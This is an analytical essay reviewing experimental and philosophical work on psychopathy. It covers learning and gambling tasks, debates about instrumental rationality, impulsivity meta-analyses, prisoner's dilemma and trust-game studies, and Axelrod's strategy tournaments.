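In 1957 the psychologist David Lykken tested psychopathic people on what he called a mental maze. It had 20 choice points with four levers at each. One lever moved the participant to the next point, and one of the three wrong levers gave an electric shock. By going through the maze repeatedly, participants could learn the route and learn to avoid the levers that gave shocks. Psychologists call the second kind of learning passive avoidance, because the person escapes punishment by not doing something. Someone who hadn't learned to avoid these levers would get a shock on about a third of their wrong presses.

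The philosophers Jurjako and Malatesti (2016), in *Instrumental rationality in psychopathy*, describe an experiment in which psychopathic participants were more likely than the comparison group to press levers that gave shocks. Later experiments suggest something narrower than an inability to learn from punishment. Newman and Kosson (1986), in *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, point out that the difference had appeared when mistakes led to a shock but not when they cost money. This pattern need not involve any failure to learn, because people who mind losing money but don't much mind shocks act sensibly if they avoid only the mistakes that cost money.

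Psychopathic participants did perform worse when they could win money as well as lose it. Newman had found this in psychopathic delinquents, and he and Kosson set out to repeat the result with 60 adult prisoners. According to Jurjako and Malatesti, psychopathic participants do as well as others when their only aim is to avoid punishment. The weakness seems to appear when they can also earn a reward. This is a disadvantage for a ruthless person, because fraud and betrayal usually combine a reward with a risk of punishment.

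### The card game

*Response perseveration in psychopaths* (Newman, Patterson and Kosson, 1987) describes a card game that can be used to calculate how much money this weakness loses a player. The player starts with ten chips, each worth a small sum of money, and plays from a pack of 100 cards on a computer screen. Before each card, the player decides whether to play or quit for good. A face card or an ace wins a chip, and a number card loses one.

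The experimenters arranged the pack so that, according to Jurjako and Malatesti, the chance of losing rises by ten percentage points with every ten cards until the player cannot win at all. The chance of winning must then be 90% for the first ten cards, 80% for the next ten, and zero for the last ten. A player can expect nine wins and one loss in the first ten cards, for a gain of eight chips.

| Cards | Chance of winning | Expected change in chips | Total gain if the player quits here |
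|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | +8 | +8 |
| 11–20 | 80% | +6 | +14 |
| 21–30 | 70% | +4 | +18 |
| 31–40 | 60% | +2 | +20 |
| 41–50 | 50% | 0 | +20 |
| 51–60 | 40% | −2 | +18 |
| 61–70 | 30% | −4 | +14 |
| 71–80 | 20% | −6 | +8 |
| 81–90 | 10% | −8 | 0 |
| 91–100 | 0% | −10 | −10 |

A player who starts with ten chips can expect to leave with 30 by stopping halfway through the pack, but will leave with nothing after playing all of it. Newman and his colleagues found that psychopathic participants played longer than the comparison group, even as their losses mounted. Other researchers found the same in children with psychopathic tendencies.

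The experimenters measured how many cards people played, which is only a rough guide to how well they did. Quitting after ten cards earns eight chips, the same as quitting after 80, so an overcautious player can do as badly as a reckless one. Players can also easily miss the point at which losses become more likely than wins. After 70 cards, a typical player has won 42 times and lost 28 times, which looks like a good record, although only three of the last ten cards were winners. Total losses do not equal total wins until the ninetieth card. Someone who judges by the whole record will therefore keep playing long after the odds have turned against them.

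Psychopathic players did as well as anyone else when the experimenters displayed their net earnings and made them pause before each decision. They evidently understood the game and wanted the money, but they didn't stop to consider how they were doing unless someone made them.

### Reversal learning and the Iowa gambling task

In a reversal task, the participant chooses between two shapes on a screen, and the computer responds "correct" or "incorrect". Once the participant has learned which shape is right, the experimenter reverses the rule without warning. *Risky decisions and response reversal* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2002) used a version with nine stages, including three reversals. Psychopathic participants learn the first rule without much difficulty, but they tend to make more errors after the switch and take longer to adapt. The equivalent outside the laboratory might be a swindler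 who keeps using a story that his victims have begun to recognise.

Mitchell and colleagues also used the Iowa gambling task, in which players draw 100 cards from four decks, usually for play money. Ten cards from either of the two bad decks bring $1,000 in winnings and $1,250 in losses, a net loss of $250. Ten cards from either good deck bring only $500 in winnings but just $250 in losses, a net gain of $250. Over the whole task, a player would lose $2,500 by drawing only from the bad decks or gain $2,500 by drawing only from the good ones.

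The bad decks look better at first because each card pays $100 instead of $50. In one of them, the whole loss comes on a single card out of ten. If that card is equally likely to be in any of the ten positions, half of the people who draw five cards will have seen only gains. Psychopathic participants favoured the bad decks over the game as a whole and showed less sign of learning to avoid them.

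### Whether these failures are irrational

Heidi Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that psychopaths have impaired practical reason. Part of her case rests on Kant's principle that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means within their power. In the gambling task, the player's end is to win money, and learning to choose the good decks is a necessary means. On average, psychopathic players are worse at this than other people. Maibom concludes that they fail to will the means to their own ends, which is a failure of instrumental rationality.

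Jurjako and Malatesti reply that the argument depends on what "within their power" means. If it meant that a rational person always succeeds, bad luck would count as irrationality. Their example is someone who shoots at a friend's attacker and accidentally hits the friend. The phrase also cannot mean whatever an average person would manage in the same position, because a blind person who picks apples by taste is perfectly rational, even though sighted people can pick them by colour.

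Jurjako and Malatesti hold that a means is within someone's power only if that person has access to the relevant information. They borrow an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which someone orders a gin and tonic, is given petrol and drinks it. The drinker has made a serious mistake but has not reasoned badly. Jurjako and Malatesti think psychopathic players are in a similar position, because these players do not notice that the cards have become unfavourable.

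Two leading theories of psychopathy fit this interpretation. Newman and his colleagues hold that when psychopathic people focus on a reward, they do not automatically notice anything else. James Blair and his colleagues hold that the brain mechanisms that attach an unpleasant feeling to bad options work poorly in psychopathy. On either theory, the warning does not affect the decision.

Newman's theory also predicts that psychopathic people should sometimes do better than others, and in one experiment they did. Participants had to respond to the middle letter in a row and ignore the letters on either side. When a cue showed in advance where the target would appear, the surrounding letters distracted psychopathic participants less than other participants. When the cue highlighted the distracting letters too, the groups did about equally well. A narrow focus helps when everything outside it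 is irrelevant, but in the card game it makes players overlook losses they need to notice.

A short pause was enough for psychopathic players to use the information, so one could object that they had it all along. Jurjako and Malatesti answer that the pause changes the task, because it lets people direct their attention deliberately, while the original game depends on attention shifting by itself. Players who can use the information after a pause could not necessarily have used it without one.

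This reply makes psychopathic offenders look more rational but no more successful. A prisoner who doesn't notice when the game turns against him leaves with nothing, whether or not philosophers call his mistake irrational. The comparison with blindness is also too generous, because blind people know that they cannot see and adjust for it. An offender whose schemes have repeatedly ended in arrest has some reason to suspect that he overlooks warnings. Pausing before he acts would take almost no effort, and it is hard to see why he couldn't do it. He may fail to notice this pattern too, but that becomes a weaker excuse each time the pattern repeats.

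Jurjako and Malatesti accept that evidence could prove them wrong, and they suggest asking players to say what they notice as they play. When patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, gave such reports, some said that the rule had changed, told themselves how to respond and still chose wrongly. If psychopathic players did the same, Maibom would have a much stronger case. The limited evidence from brain recordings points the other way. In a 2009 experiment with violent offenders, the early, automatic response to an error looked normal in those with psychopathy, but the later response that accompanies conscious recognition of the error was weaker.

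Other findings are harder to explain as missing information. The Yale psychologist Arielle Baskin-Sommers and her colleagues used a gambling task to study regret. PsyPost reported that people with psychopathic traits felt regret but had trouble learning from it. A person who regrets a choice must know that another one would have turned out better. The finding therefore suggests that people with these traits sometimes notice the warning without changing what they do. It is not quite the evidence Maibom needs, because someone can regret the last bet and still overlook what matters about the next one.

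Psychopathic prisoners have also done badly on the Wason selection task, a pencil-and-paper reasoning test in which participants are given a rule and asked which cards they would have to turn over to find out whether anyone has broken it. *Psychopaths Are Impaired in Social Exchange and Precautionary Reasoning* compared psychopathic prisoners with matched prisoners on several kinds of rule. The psychopathic group did worse on rules about fair exchange and precautions, such as wearing goggles when using a chainsaw. A narrow focus is a less convincing explanation here, because participants had all the information they needed in front of them and no diminishing reward to pursue.

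### Carelessness about their own future

The laboratory tasks last about an hour, but the philosophical case against the psychopath as a skilled egoist rests largely on how psychopaths live. Monique Wonderly, in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, retells a story from Robert Hare, who developed the PCL-R. A man on his way to a party wanted to buy beer but realised he had left his wallet at home. Instead of walking back for it, he picked up a heavy piece of wood, robbed the nearest petrol station and seriously injured the attendant.

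He risked years in prison to save himself a short walk. A moral constraint would have stopped him, but so would briefly considering what he could lose. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett, whose work Wonderly discusses, uses such cases to argue that psychopaths are at best rational in the short term. They adopt means disproportionate to their ends, and their ends keep changing. Someone might plan in the morning to become a professional athlete and by evening to become a doctor, without training for either.

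Gary Watson (2013), in *Psychopathic Agency and Prudential Deficits*, observes that psychopaths seem "as careless of themselves as they are of others". He explores the hypothesis that they neglect both other people's interests and their own future because they cannot step back from an impulse and assess whether it is worth acting on. If Watson is right, the same inability that frees psychopaths from morality also makes them bad at looking after themselves, so it is a mistake to think of them as efficient egoists who merely lack morality.

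Sentimentalists such as Jesse Prinz and Shaun Nichols, who hold that moral judgement depends on emotion, argue that psychopaths reason normally but lack the feelings that would make them care about right and wrong. On this account, psychopaths come close to the ruthless agent of the popular argument, with intact reason and no scruples. Rationalists such as Maibom and Kennett, who connect morality with practical reason, answer that psychopaths' reasoning is also impaired, and that this could explain their moral failings just as well as a lack of feeling could.

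Larsen (2022), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies and 4,376 people that found only subtle differences in psychopaths' moral judgement, none of them robust. This challenges both sides' assumption that psychopaths have a serious deficit that needs explaining. Larsen suggests that psychopathy may involve weakened rather than absent emotions, with correspondingly small effects on moral judgement. If so, the offenders in these experiments may know that robbery is wrong, and may feel it to some extent. They would then be poor examples of agents without scruples, as well as of careful planners.

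Stories like the beer robbery show that some psychopathic people ruin themselves for very little, but not how many do. Hare chose a striking case for his book and would have left out a man who went home for his wallet instead of committing a robbery. The pattern is also partly built into the diagnosis, since a lack of realistic long-term goals is an item on the PCL-R. Laboratory tasks are useful because they measure performance separately from the diagnosis.

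### How large the deficits are

Many of the classic experiments compared small groups. Gillespie, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Psychopathy and response inhibition*, pooled later research on the ability to hold back an action, a basic component of self-control. In a go/no-go task, the participant presses a button for a common signal until pressing becomes a habit, but must not press it for a rare one. In a stop-signal task, the signal to stop comes after the participant has begun to respond.

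Across 17 studies with 1,394 participants, Gillespie and colleagues found that psychopathy correlated at −0.14 with performance on tests of how well people stop themselves. Psychopathic traits therefore account for about 2% of the variation in performance. Among 100 people with high psychopathic traits, about 43 would perform above average on such a test, compared with about 57 of 100 people with low traits. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.25 to −0.03, so the true link could be moderate or close to nothing. Gillespie and colleagues question whether trouble with stopping should count as a central feature of psychopathy.

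A single small study can settle little about a correlation of this size. Researchers would need about 301 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the largest study in the review had 298. The typical study had about a 20% chance. When studies are this small, the ones that find a significant difference tend to exaggerate it, and some of the famous early results may be exaggerated too.

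But Gillespie and colleagues deliberately left out tasks that involve rewards and punishments or learning by trial and error. Their figure therefore does not cover the maze, the card game, reversal learning or the Iowa task, the tasks on which psychopathic people have looked worst. Someone may be able to stop himself from pressing a button almost as well as anyone else and still be unable to quit a game that has stopped paying.

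Evidence on more complicated tasks is mixed. Gillespie and colleagues cite two earlier meta-analyses of psychopathy and general cognitive tests, which found deficits of 0.25 and 0.42 standard deviations. These small to medium differences leave much overlap between the groups. Eisenbarth and colleagues found psychopathy unrelated to performance on emotional tasks, including some on decision-making.

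*Dissecting how psychopathic traits are linked to learning in different contexts* (2025) describes a learning task in which the correct answer was stable in some phases and kept changing in others. When it kept changing, accuracy correlated at −0.22 with an impulsive lifestyle and at −0.23 with antisocial traits, but only in trials with a social element. This agrees with the older finding that psychopathic people are slow to adapt when the rules change, but the effects are small, and the analysis tested so many correlations that some could be due to chance. Participants who scored higher on these traits did not wager more points than others, though simply reckless people would be expected to.

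These results suggest that psychopathic offenders have a modest weakness in particular conditions, especially when a previously reliable reward becomes unreliable. The results don't support the idea that psychopathic people are generally incompetent, or that they have the superior cunning popular books attribute to them.

### Prison samples

Researchers have run most of the classic experiments in prisons, where they mainly meet people whose plans have failed. Suppose that half of 1,000 callous people are impulsive and half are self-controlled, and that 40% of the impulsive ones and 5% of the self-controlled ones go to prison. The prison then holds 200 impulsive callous people and 25 self-controlled ones, a ratio of eight to one. A psychologist who recruits there may wrongly conclude that callous people in general can't control themselves.

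Selection of this kind can't fully explain the difference, because many of the studies compared psychopathic prisoners with other prisoners, who had also been caught. Gillespie and colleagues found almost the same correlation in criminal samples (−0.137) as in non-criminal ones (−0.135), but the estimate for criminal samples is so imprecise that it is compatible with either a sizeable deficit or none.

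The non-criminal samples cannot replace studies of successful ruthless people. They consist largely of students and community volunteers, few of whom have extreme traits and many of whom have had little time to succeed or fail. Someone who became rich by lying and manipulating others, whether legally or without getting caught, is unlikely to appear in either the offender or the non-criminal samples.

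### Callousness and impulsivity

A more serious problem is that the diagnosis combines callousness with impulsivity, so either trait could explain why psychopathic offenders do worse at the card game. Impulsivity is the more obvious explanation, since the task requires people to stop in time but doesn't require concern for others.

One way to separate the effects of psychopathy from those of antisocial behaviour is to compare psychopathic offenders with other offenders who are about as antisocial. De Brito and colleagues (2013) did this in *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders*, which studied violent men with antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based mainly on a history of rule-breaking and reckless behaviour. On a reversal-learning task, those with psychopathy made 14.1 errors on average, those without it made 15.7, and men who were not offenders made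 9.6. The two groups of offenders did not differ significantly, so the additional traits of psychopathy did not seem to make the men worse at the task. However, the analysis included only 55 men and could have missed a moderate difference.

Researchers can also look at each group of traits separately. For *Identifying distinct profiles of impulsivity for the four facets of psychopathy* (2023), West, Psederska and colleagues interviewed and tested 479 people in Bulgaria, more than half of them former drug users. They used a version of the checklist that splits Factor 1 into an interpersonal and an affective facet, and Factor 2 into a lifestyle and an antisocial facet.

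The researchers compared these facets with several kinds of impulsivity, including how steeply people discount delayed rewards. They assumed that a person values an amount A received after D days at A/(1 + kD), where a higher k means less patience. For example, $100 in 30 days is worth about $77 today to someone with a k of 0.01, but about $32 to someone with a k of 0.07, the average in this sample.

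The table gives three of the results. Each number is the difference in a facet score, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in that kind of impulsivity, with the other kinds held equal.

| Facet | Acting rashly when elated | Discounting delayed money | General impulsivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Affective | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
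| Lifestyle | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Antisocial | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

General impulsivity was associated only with the lifestyle facet, which itself includes impulsivity. But people who scored high on any facet, including the callous ones, tended to act rashly when elated and to prefer money now to more money later. This is evidence against the idea that callous people are typically cool and patient, and is what Watson's hypothesis would predict.

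The study by West and colleagues does not show that callousness itself makes people impatient, because they analysed each facet separately, without controlling for the other three. Callous participants may have been impatient only because many of them also had high lifestyle and antisocial scores. West and colleagues also measured rashness with a questionnaire, and people who score high on psychopathy may enjoy describing themselves as wild.

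Tests of the ability to hold back an action are also inconclusive. Some earlier studies linked interpersonal and affective traits, such as manipulativeness and callousness, to better control, while others found no link or the reverse. Gillespie and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups of traits. In *Effects of Psychopathy on Neurocognitive Domains of Impulsivity*, the interpersonal and affective traits were linked to better control among people dependent on heroin and worse control among people dependent on amphetamines.

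A fair test would compare callous and caring people with the same degree of self-control, on tasks that can reward risk-taking. The experiments with psychopathic offenders fall far short of that. They do undermine the inference that psychopaths are efficient because they lack a conscience, since the best-known examples of people without a conscience often play a losing game for too long. They provide much less evidence about callous people who can wait, keep track of losses and stop in time.

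If Watson is right, such people should be rare, because the ability to step back from an impulse would also make a person more considerate. But that would only explain how human beings usually become callous. Someone who can step back, and who considers other people's interests only to work out how to exploit them, might still do well.

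## Students and prisoners with psychopathic traits in the prisoner's dilemma

Unlike the gambling tasks, a prisoner's dilemma lets a callous player profit at someone else's expense.

Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026), in *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, gave the Levenson questionnaire to 448 male students at a Canadian university and recruited players from the top and bottom quarters of scores. The 31 high scorers averaged 66 on a scale from 26 to 104, and the 29 low scorers averaged 45. Pairs of students sat back to back and played 40 rounds on laptops without talking. They earned one cent per point, plus a fixed $5 and course credit.

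A player who defected against a cooperator got 5 points and the cooperator got 0. Mutual cooperation gave each player 2.5 points and mutual defection gave each 1. In the usual version of the game, players score more by cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. Balbuena and colleagues made the two equal, so a one-sided betrayal moves points from one player to the other, and the pair's total falls below 5 only when both defect. These payoffs should favor ruthless players more than the usual ones do.

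The high scorers did not defect significantly more than the low scorers. When unprovoked (in the first round or just after their partner had cooperated), they defected 42% of the time, compared with 45% for the low scorers. They retaliated more, defecting after 78% of their partner's defections, compared with 68% for the low scorers. But the test of that difference treated every round as independent, although all the rounds came from the same 60 people, so the difference is less certain than it looks.

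Players who scored high on psychopathic traits averaged 73.48 points, and low scorers averaged 74.00. Each player would have earned 100 if both players in a pair had cooperated in every round. The average pair fell about 53 points short of the 200 available, and each round of mutual defection lowers a pair's total by 3 points, so both players must have defected in 17 or 18 of the 40 rounds. With so few players, the true difference between the groups could be about 11 points in either direction.

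### How the totals came out equal

Although the totals were similar, defection differed between types of pair. There were 8 pairs of low scorers, 9 pairs of high scorers and 13 mixed pairs. The odds of defection in mixed pairs were about half those in the other pairs. For example, if players in the other pairs defected 60% of the time, players in mixed pairs would have defected about 41% of the time.

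The table shows how many more or fewer points per round a player earned than a low scorer playing another low scorer. The figures are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for the player's own choice, the partner's previous move and the round.

| | Against a low scorer | Against a high scorer |
|---|---|---|
| **Low scorer** | 0 | +0.33 |
| **High scorer** | +0.54 | −0.17 |

High scorers did best against low scorers and worst against each other. Of the 31 high scorers, 13 met a low scorer and 18 met another high scorer, which gives an average of +0.13 per round. Of the 29 low scorers, 13 met a high scorer and 16 met another low scorer, which gives an average of +0.15. Over 40 rounds, the difference is less than one point.

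A different mixture of players would have changed the result. If h is the proportion of high scorers among a player's possible partners, a high scorer can expect 0.54 − 0.71h and a low scorer 0.33h. The two are equal when h is about 52%, which happened to be the proportion of high scorers among the students in the experiment. If only one partner in ten were a high scorer, high scorers would finish about 17 points ahead. These figures are rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the 0.54 runs from 0.04 to 1.05 and the 0.33 could easily be zero.

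Balbuena and colleagues suggest that the high scorers' readiness to retaliate deterred their partners from defecting. That would explain the results for mixed pairs, but in pairs of high scorers, both players faced this deterrent and still defected often. Nobody interviewed the players afterwards, so we don't know whether they retaliated to protect themselves, to teach their partner a lesson or out of spite.

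### Tit-for-tat against simulated students

Balbuena and colleagues then programmed two computer players to defect as often as the low-scoring and high-scoring students had. They started with a population of 90% simulated low scorers, 5% simulated high scorers and 5% tit-for-tat players. Strategies that earned more than average became more common in the next generation, and each run continued until two of the three strategies had almost disappeared. Tit-for-tat won all 50 runs. The table shows the left-hand player's expected points over 40 rounds.

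| | Against low scorer | Against high scorer | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low scorer** | 80 | 74 | 82 |
| **High scorer** | 81 | 75 | 78 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 78 | 74 | 100 |

When tit-for-tat plays either kind of student, it earns 4 points less than the student, but two tit-for-tat players never betray each other and earn 100 each. Without tit-for-tat, high scorers would replace low scorers, because they earn one point more against either kind of student. The population would then average 75 points, compared with 80 if everyone were a low scorer.

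In a second set of 50 runs, the researchers replaced tit-for-tat with a less reliable variant that defected without provocation 15% of the time and left 15% of defections unpunished. The high scorers eliminated both other strategies in every run. Two players using the variant earn only 86 points each from one another because they keep provoking retaliation, and those points don't make up for what they lose to the students.

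The simulation may overstate how well tit-for-tat does, because it was a round robin, in which every strategy plays every other and itself. If players instead met in proportion to their numbers, a tit-for-tat player would at first meet another only once in 20 games. It would average 78.9 points, less than the low scorers' 79.8 or the high scorers' 80.6, so tit-for-tat's share of the players would shrink at first. The simulated students also behave the same way with everyone. In the simulation, a low scorer loses 6 points by meeting a high scorer instead of another low scorer, whereas the real low scorers do not seem to have lost anything.

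### Defection against less valuable partners

*Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games* describes the psychologist Linda Mealey's theory that people high in primary psychopathy follow a fixed antisocial strategy. But it also notes that players known for defecting may find fewer people willing to deal with them. In *The strategy of psychopathy*, Gervais, Kline and colleagues (2013) proposed that people with milder traits are more selective and defect mainly against partners who have little to offer them.

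They tested this on 105 American students. In groups of three, strangers of the same sex talked for ten minutes without knowing that a game would follow. Each student then received $3 for each of the other two and chose whether to keep it or give it to that person. The experimenters doubled any money given. If two students both gave, each got $6, and if both kept, each got $3. If only one gave, that student got nothing and the other got $9. The students chose to give about two-thirds of the time.

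Students with higher primary psychopathy scores were less likely to give to a partner who had interrupted them often, or with whom they had found no common ground, such as a shared acquaintance or academic subject. Gervais and colleagues interpreted both as signs that the partner had low value, either as poor company or as someone the student was unlikely to meet again.

This selectivity would make sense in ordinary life, but it was not the best way to make money in the experiment. Keeping the $3 left a player $3 better off whatever the other person did. The experimenters gave one person in each group a random payment, so that nobody could work out the others' choices from the money. A perfectly calculating ruthless agent would have kept everything. Students with high primary scores who gave to promising partners may have been following a habit that serves them well elsewhere, or may have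 doubted that their choices were secret.

The evidence for selectivity is also somewhat indirect. More than 90% of the students treated both partners the same way, so few can have given to a valuable partner but not to a less valuable one. The pattern must come largely from comparing different students who had different conversations.

Ellwood (2021) reports in *Subclinical psychopathy is associated with strategic social behavior* that other players were no more likely to defect against students with high primary scores or to expect defection from them. These students therefore gained $3 each time they defected, with no visible penalty. But with only one game, a partner had no chance to respond.

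### Whether people can recognise a defector

Frank's theory of conscience and Gauthier's recognition condition both require that people can tell whom to trust, and the same experiment tested whether they can. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) asked the students after the game to guess what each partner had done, and paid them $1 for each correct answer. The students were right 109 times out of 206, compared with about 108 expected by chance.

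The students usually guessed that their partner had made the same choice as they had (177 of 204 cases). In one analysis that allowed for this tendency, they expected people with higher primary scores to be more cooperative, which may reflect the charm often associated with psychopathy.

Other students watched videos of the conversations. Those who knew they would have to predict the players' choices did no better than chance. Those who didn't know got 228 of 409 guesses right, compared with about 210 expected by chance, a difference just short of statistical significance. Players who most often crossed their arms, leaned back or touched their hands and faces were no more likely to defect, although an earlier experiment had linked these gestures to untrustworthiness.

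If people generally judge strangers this badly, Gauthier's condition fails, and a conscience cannot attract partners in the way Frank proposed.

The experiment is a demanding test, however. Manson and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people guessed better than chance. In one by Frank and two co-authors, players talked for half an hour, knew about the game and could make promises. A promise gives people more to judge than small talk about college. In Manson's experiment, players also chose before they guessed, and may have wanted to believe that their partner had made the same choice.

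People may also sense that a stranger is callous without knowing whether the stranger will defect in a particular game, especially if callous people defect selectively. In *General trust impedes perception of self-reported primary psychopathy*, Manson, Gervais and Bryant (2018) showed 108 students 90-second clips of conversations between strangers. The students' ratings of the speakers' primary psychopathy agreed to some extent with the speakers' self-ratings, but only when the students could hear what was said. Students who were generally more trusting judged speakers who scored high less accurately.

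The results don't rule out that people learn whom to trust from experience or from what others tell them, but a patient ruthless agent could also build a good record.

### Single games in prison

Prisoners with more psychopathic traits also cooperate less, at least in single games. In *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates*, Balafoutas, García-Gallego and colleagues (2021) had 105 men in two Greek prisons play an anonymous prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 7 if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, he got 9 and the other got 1. About 55% of the men cooperated. Defectors averaged 62 on the Levenson questionnaire and cooperators averaged 55, and the two groups differed on both primary and secondary traits.

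The same men played a trust game. The first prisoner could end the game with €10 for each player or trust the second with the decision. The second could then split €40 equally, or keep €35 and leave €5 for the first. The 13 prisoners who kept the larger share averaged 65 on the questionnaire, and the 26 who split the money equally averaged 55. Psychopathic traits made no difference to whether the first prisoner trusted the second.

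Balafoutas and colleagues do not report earnings by level of psychopathy, but under the rules, defecting in the prisoner's dilemma paid 2 more than cooperating, whatever the other man did, and betraying trust paid €15 more than honouring it. The games therefore confirm the weak claim that ruthlessness earns more when nobody can respond. They cannot show what would happen if the men had to keep dealing with each other, as prisoners normally do.

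A third game, played by a different group of inmates, is harder to interpret. Prisoners acting as public officials chose between two firms, one of which might offer a larger bribe and a worse project. Those who took the largest bribe averaged 40 on the questionnaire, while those who chose the better project averaged 25.75. The lowest possible score on the full questionnaire is 26, so probably either some men skipped questions or the scoring was wrong. The researchers also suspected that some prisoners doubted that the study was independent of the prison authorities and answered to look good.

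### The threat of punishment

A ruthless agent should behave better when others can punish it. In *Selective Fair Behavior as a Function of Psychopathic Traits*, Osumi and Ohira (2017) asked 348 Japanese students how they would divide 1,000 yen with another person in two imaginary games. In the dictator game, the other person had to accept any offer. In the ultimatum game, the other person could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The students made each decision twice, once with a stranger as the other person and once with a friend.

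| | Average offer | Change in offer for each extra point of primary psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| **Stranger, who must accept** | 372 yen | −9.1 yen |
| **Stranger, who can reject** | 493 yen | −3.1 yen |
| **Friend, who must accept** | 462 yen | −2.1 yen |
| **Friend, who can reject** | 500 yen | −0.9 yen |

A student who scored 10 points higher on primary psychopathy would offer a stranger about 91 yen less when the stranger had to accept, but only 31 yen less when the stranger could refuse. When the recipient was a friend, both differences were too small to distinguish from zero. Secondary psychopathic traits did not affect how students responded to the threat of rejection or to friendship.

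The remaining 31 yen could be a good bet. In earlier experiments, people often rejected offers below 20% of the money, and an offer of about 460 out of 1,000 is far above that. A student who offered that amount would keep a little more than others at little extra risk. Such an offer is closer to the popular idea of a calculating egoist than anything in the card games.

The students exchanged no real money, however, and they saw all four situations one after another. Some may have guessed that they were supposed to treat friends better, or to be more careful when the other person could refuse. Osumi and Ohira also describe an experiment in which six offenders with primary psychopathy made smaller offers than other offenders in the dictator game but similar offers in the ultimatum game. This agrees with their own result, but the group was very small.

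However, *Mediating role of attenuated physiological arousal on the association between psychopathic traits and fairness norm violation* reports that people with more primary psychopathic traits chose unfair options more often, whether or not their partner could take revenge, and showed weaker physiological arousal while choosing. A plain and immediate threat of punishment, as in an ultimatum, may reduce unfairness in callous people, but not reliably.

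### Forgiving opponents and mixed groups

The clearest case of highly psychopathic people earning more comes from a game against a forgiving opponent. *Diminished cooperativeness of psychopaths in a prisoner's dilemma game yields higher rewards* (Mokros, Menner and colleagues, 2008) compared criminal psychopaths from high-security psychiatric hospitals with healthy adults. The psychopaths defected much more, exploited their opponent more and earned more on average. Balbuena and colleagues explain that the opponent was a computer program playing tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row.

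A player can exploit such a program by defecting every other round. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this earns 40 points in ten rounds, compared with 30 for steady cooperation. Against ordinary tit-for-tat, the same pattern earns only 25. The patients' success may therefore owe as much to the program not punishing single defections as to their own skill.

Studies disagree on whether psychopathic traits help people adapt to an opponent. Balbuena and colleagues cite research in which fearless dominance, a bold and unanxious manner with other people, helped players against forgiving opponents but hurt them against harsh ones. But in *The Influence of Opponent Strategy and Psychopathic Traits on Point Gains*, a thesis on 177 students, the effects of psychopathic traits did not depend on how harsh the computer opponent was. Students in general earned more against lenient opponents.

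Other psychopathic traits may matter more than callousness. In *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Testori, Harris and colleagues (2019) had 192 people play 30 rounds against a tit-for-two-tats program. Of the traits they measured, only fearless dominance consistently went with less cooperation, and the correlation was weak (−0.17). Coldheartedness, the trait closest to ruthlessness, had no clear effect. Testori and other colleagues studied 314 online players in *When Do Psychopathic Traits Affect Cooperative Behavior?* (2019). Disinhibited players were less likely to keep cooperating from one round to the next, though they cooperated as much overall as others did.

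In a group, one player's defection can change how everyone else behaves. For *How group composition affects cooperation in fixed networks* (2019), Testori, Hoyle and Eisenbarth arranged 190 students in rings of 5 to 11 players. In each of 50 rounds, a player could give up 20 points so that each of their two neighbours received 60. If everyone cooperated, each player would gain 100 points per round. A player who defected while everyone else cooperated would gain 120.

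Players in the top quarter of the sample's psychopathy scores counted as high scorers. In groups where about half the players were high scorers, the odds of cooperation were about 40% of the odds in groups with none. In groups where only about a fifth were high scorers, cooperation was not significantly lower overall. Once the researchers controlled for group make-up, a player's own traits made no significant difference, which suggests that low scorers in the mixed groups also defected more.

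Players earned an average bonus of £2.75, compared with about £5 if everyone had always cooperated. A defector saves 20 points but depends on neighbours who may stop giving, so a few ruthless players could profit in a cooperative group, but a larger number would end the cooperation they profit from. However, the researchers did not report whether players who scored high on psychopathy earned more than their neighbours. The students also varied little in psychopathy, and the analysis treated players as independent even though those in the same group influenced one another.

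Selective defection and restraint under threat appear in several of these experiments, but neither appears in all of them. There is broader support for the finding that players' success depended on their opponents. High scorers and patients did well against cooperative or forgiving opponents, and high scorers did badly against each other. But players could not choose or leave their partners, so a ruthless player never had to persuade a former victim to play again.

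## Exploitative and reciprocal strategies in repeated games

People in a money game may be bored, careless or suspicious of the experimenter, whereas a computer program follows its strategy exactly. Contests between programs therefore give a cleaner test of whether exploiting others earns more than cooperating with them. They don't test motives, though, because a ruthless agent could also play a cooperative strategy.

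### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs for playing it repeatedly. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points per round, two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each, and two that always defected would get 200 each. The program with the most points over all its matches won. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) gives the full scores.

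Tit-for-tat came first with an average of 504. Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect. The eight nice programs took the first eight places, with averages from 472 to 504. The best of the other seven averaged 401, and the random program came last with 276. Nice programs got nearly 600 points each when they played one another, while the others usually scored much less against them. For example, the program in twelfth place beat tit-for-tat by 230 points to 225, but steady cooperation would have given each of them 600.

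Two of the nice programs fit the definition only loosely. They beat tit-for-tat by 600 to 595, the score when one side defects in the last two rounds. Those two rounds earned them 5 points and then 1, the same total as two more rounds of cooperation. They would have scored 602 if they had defected only in the last round.

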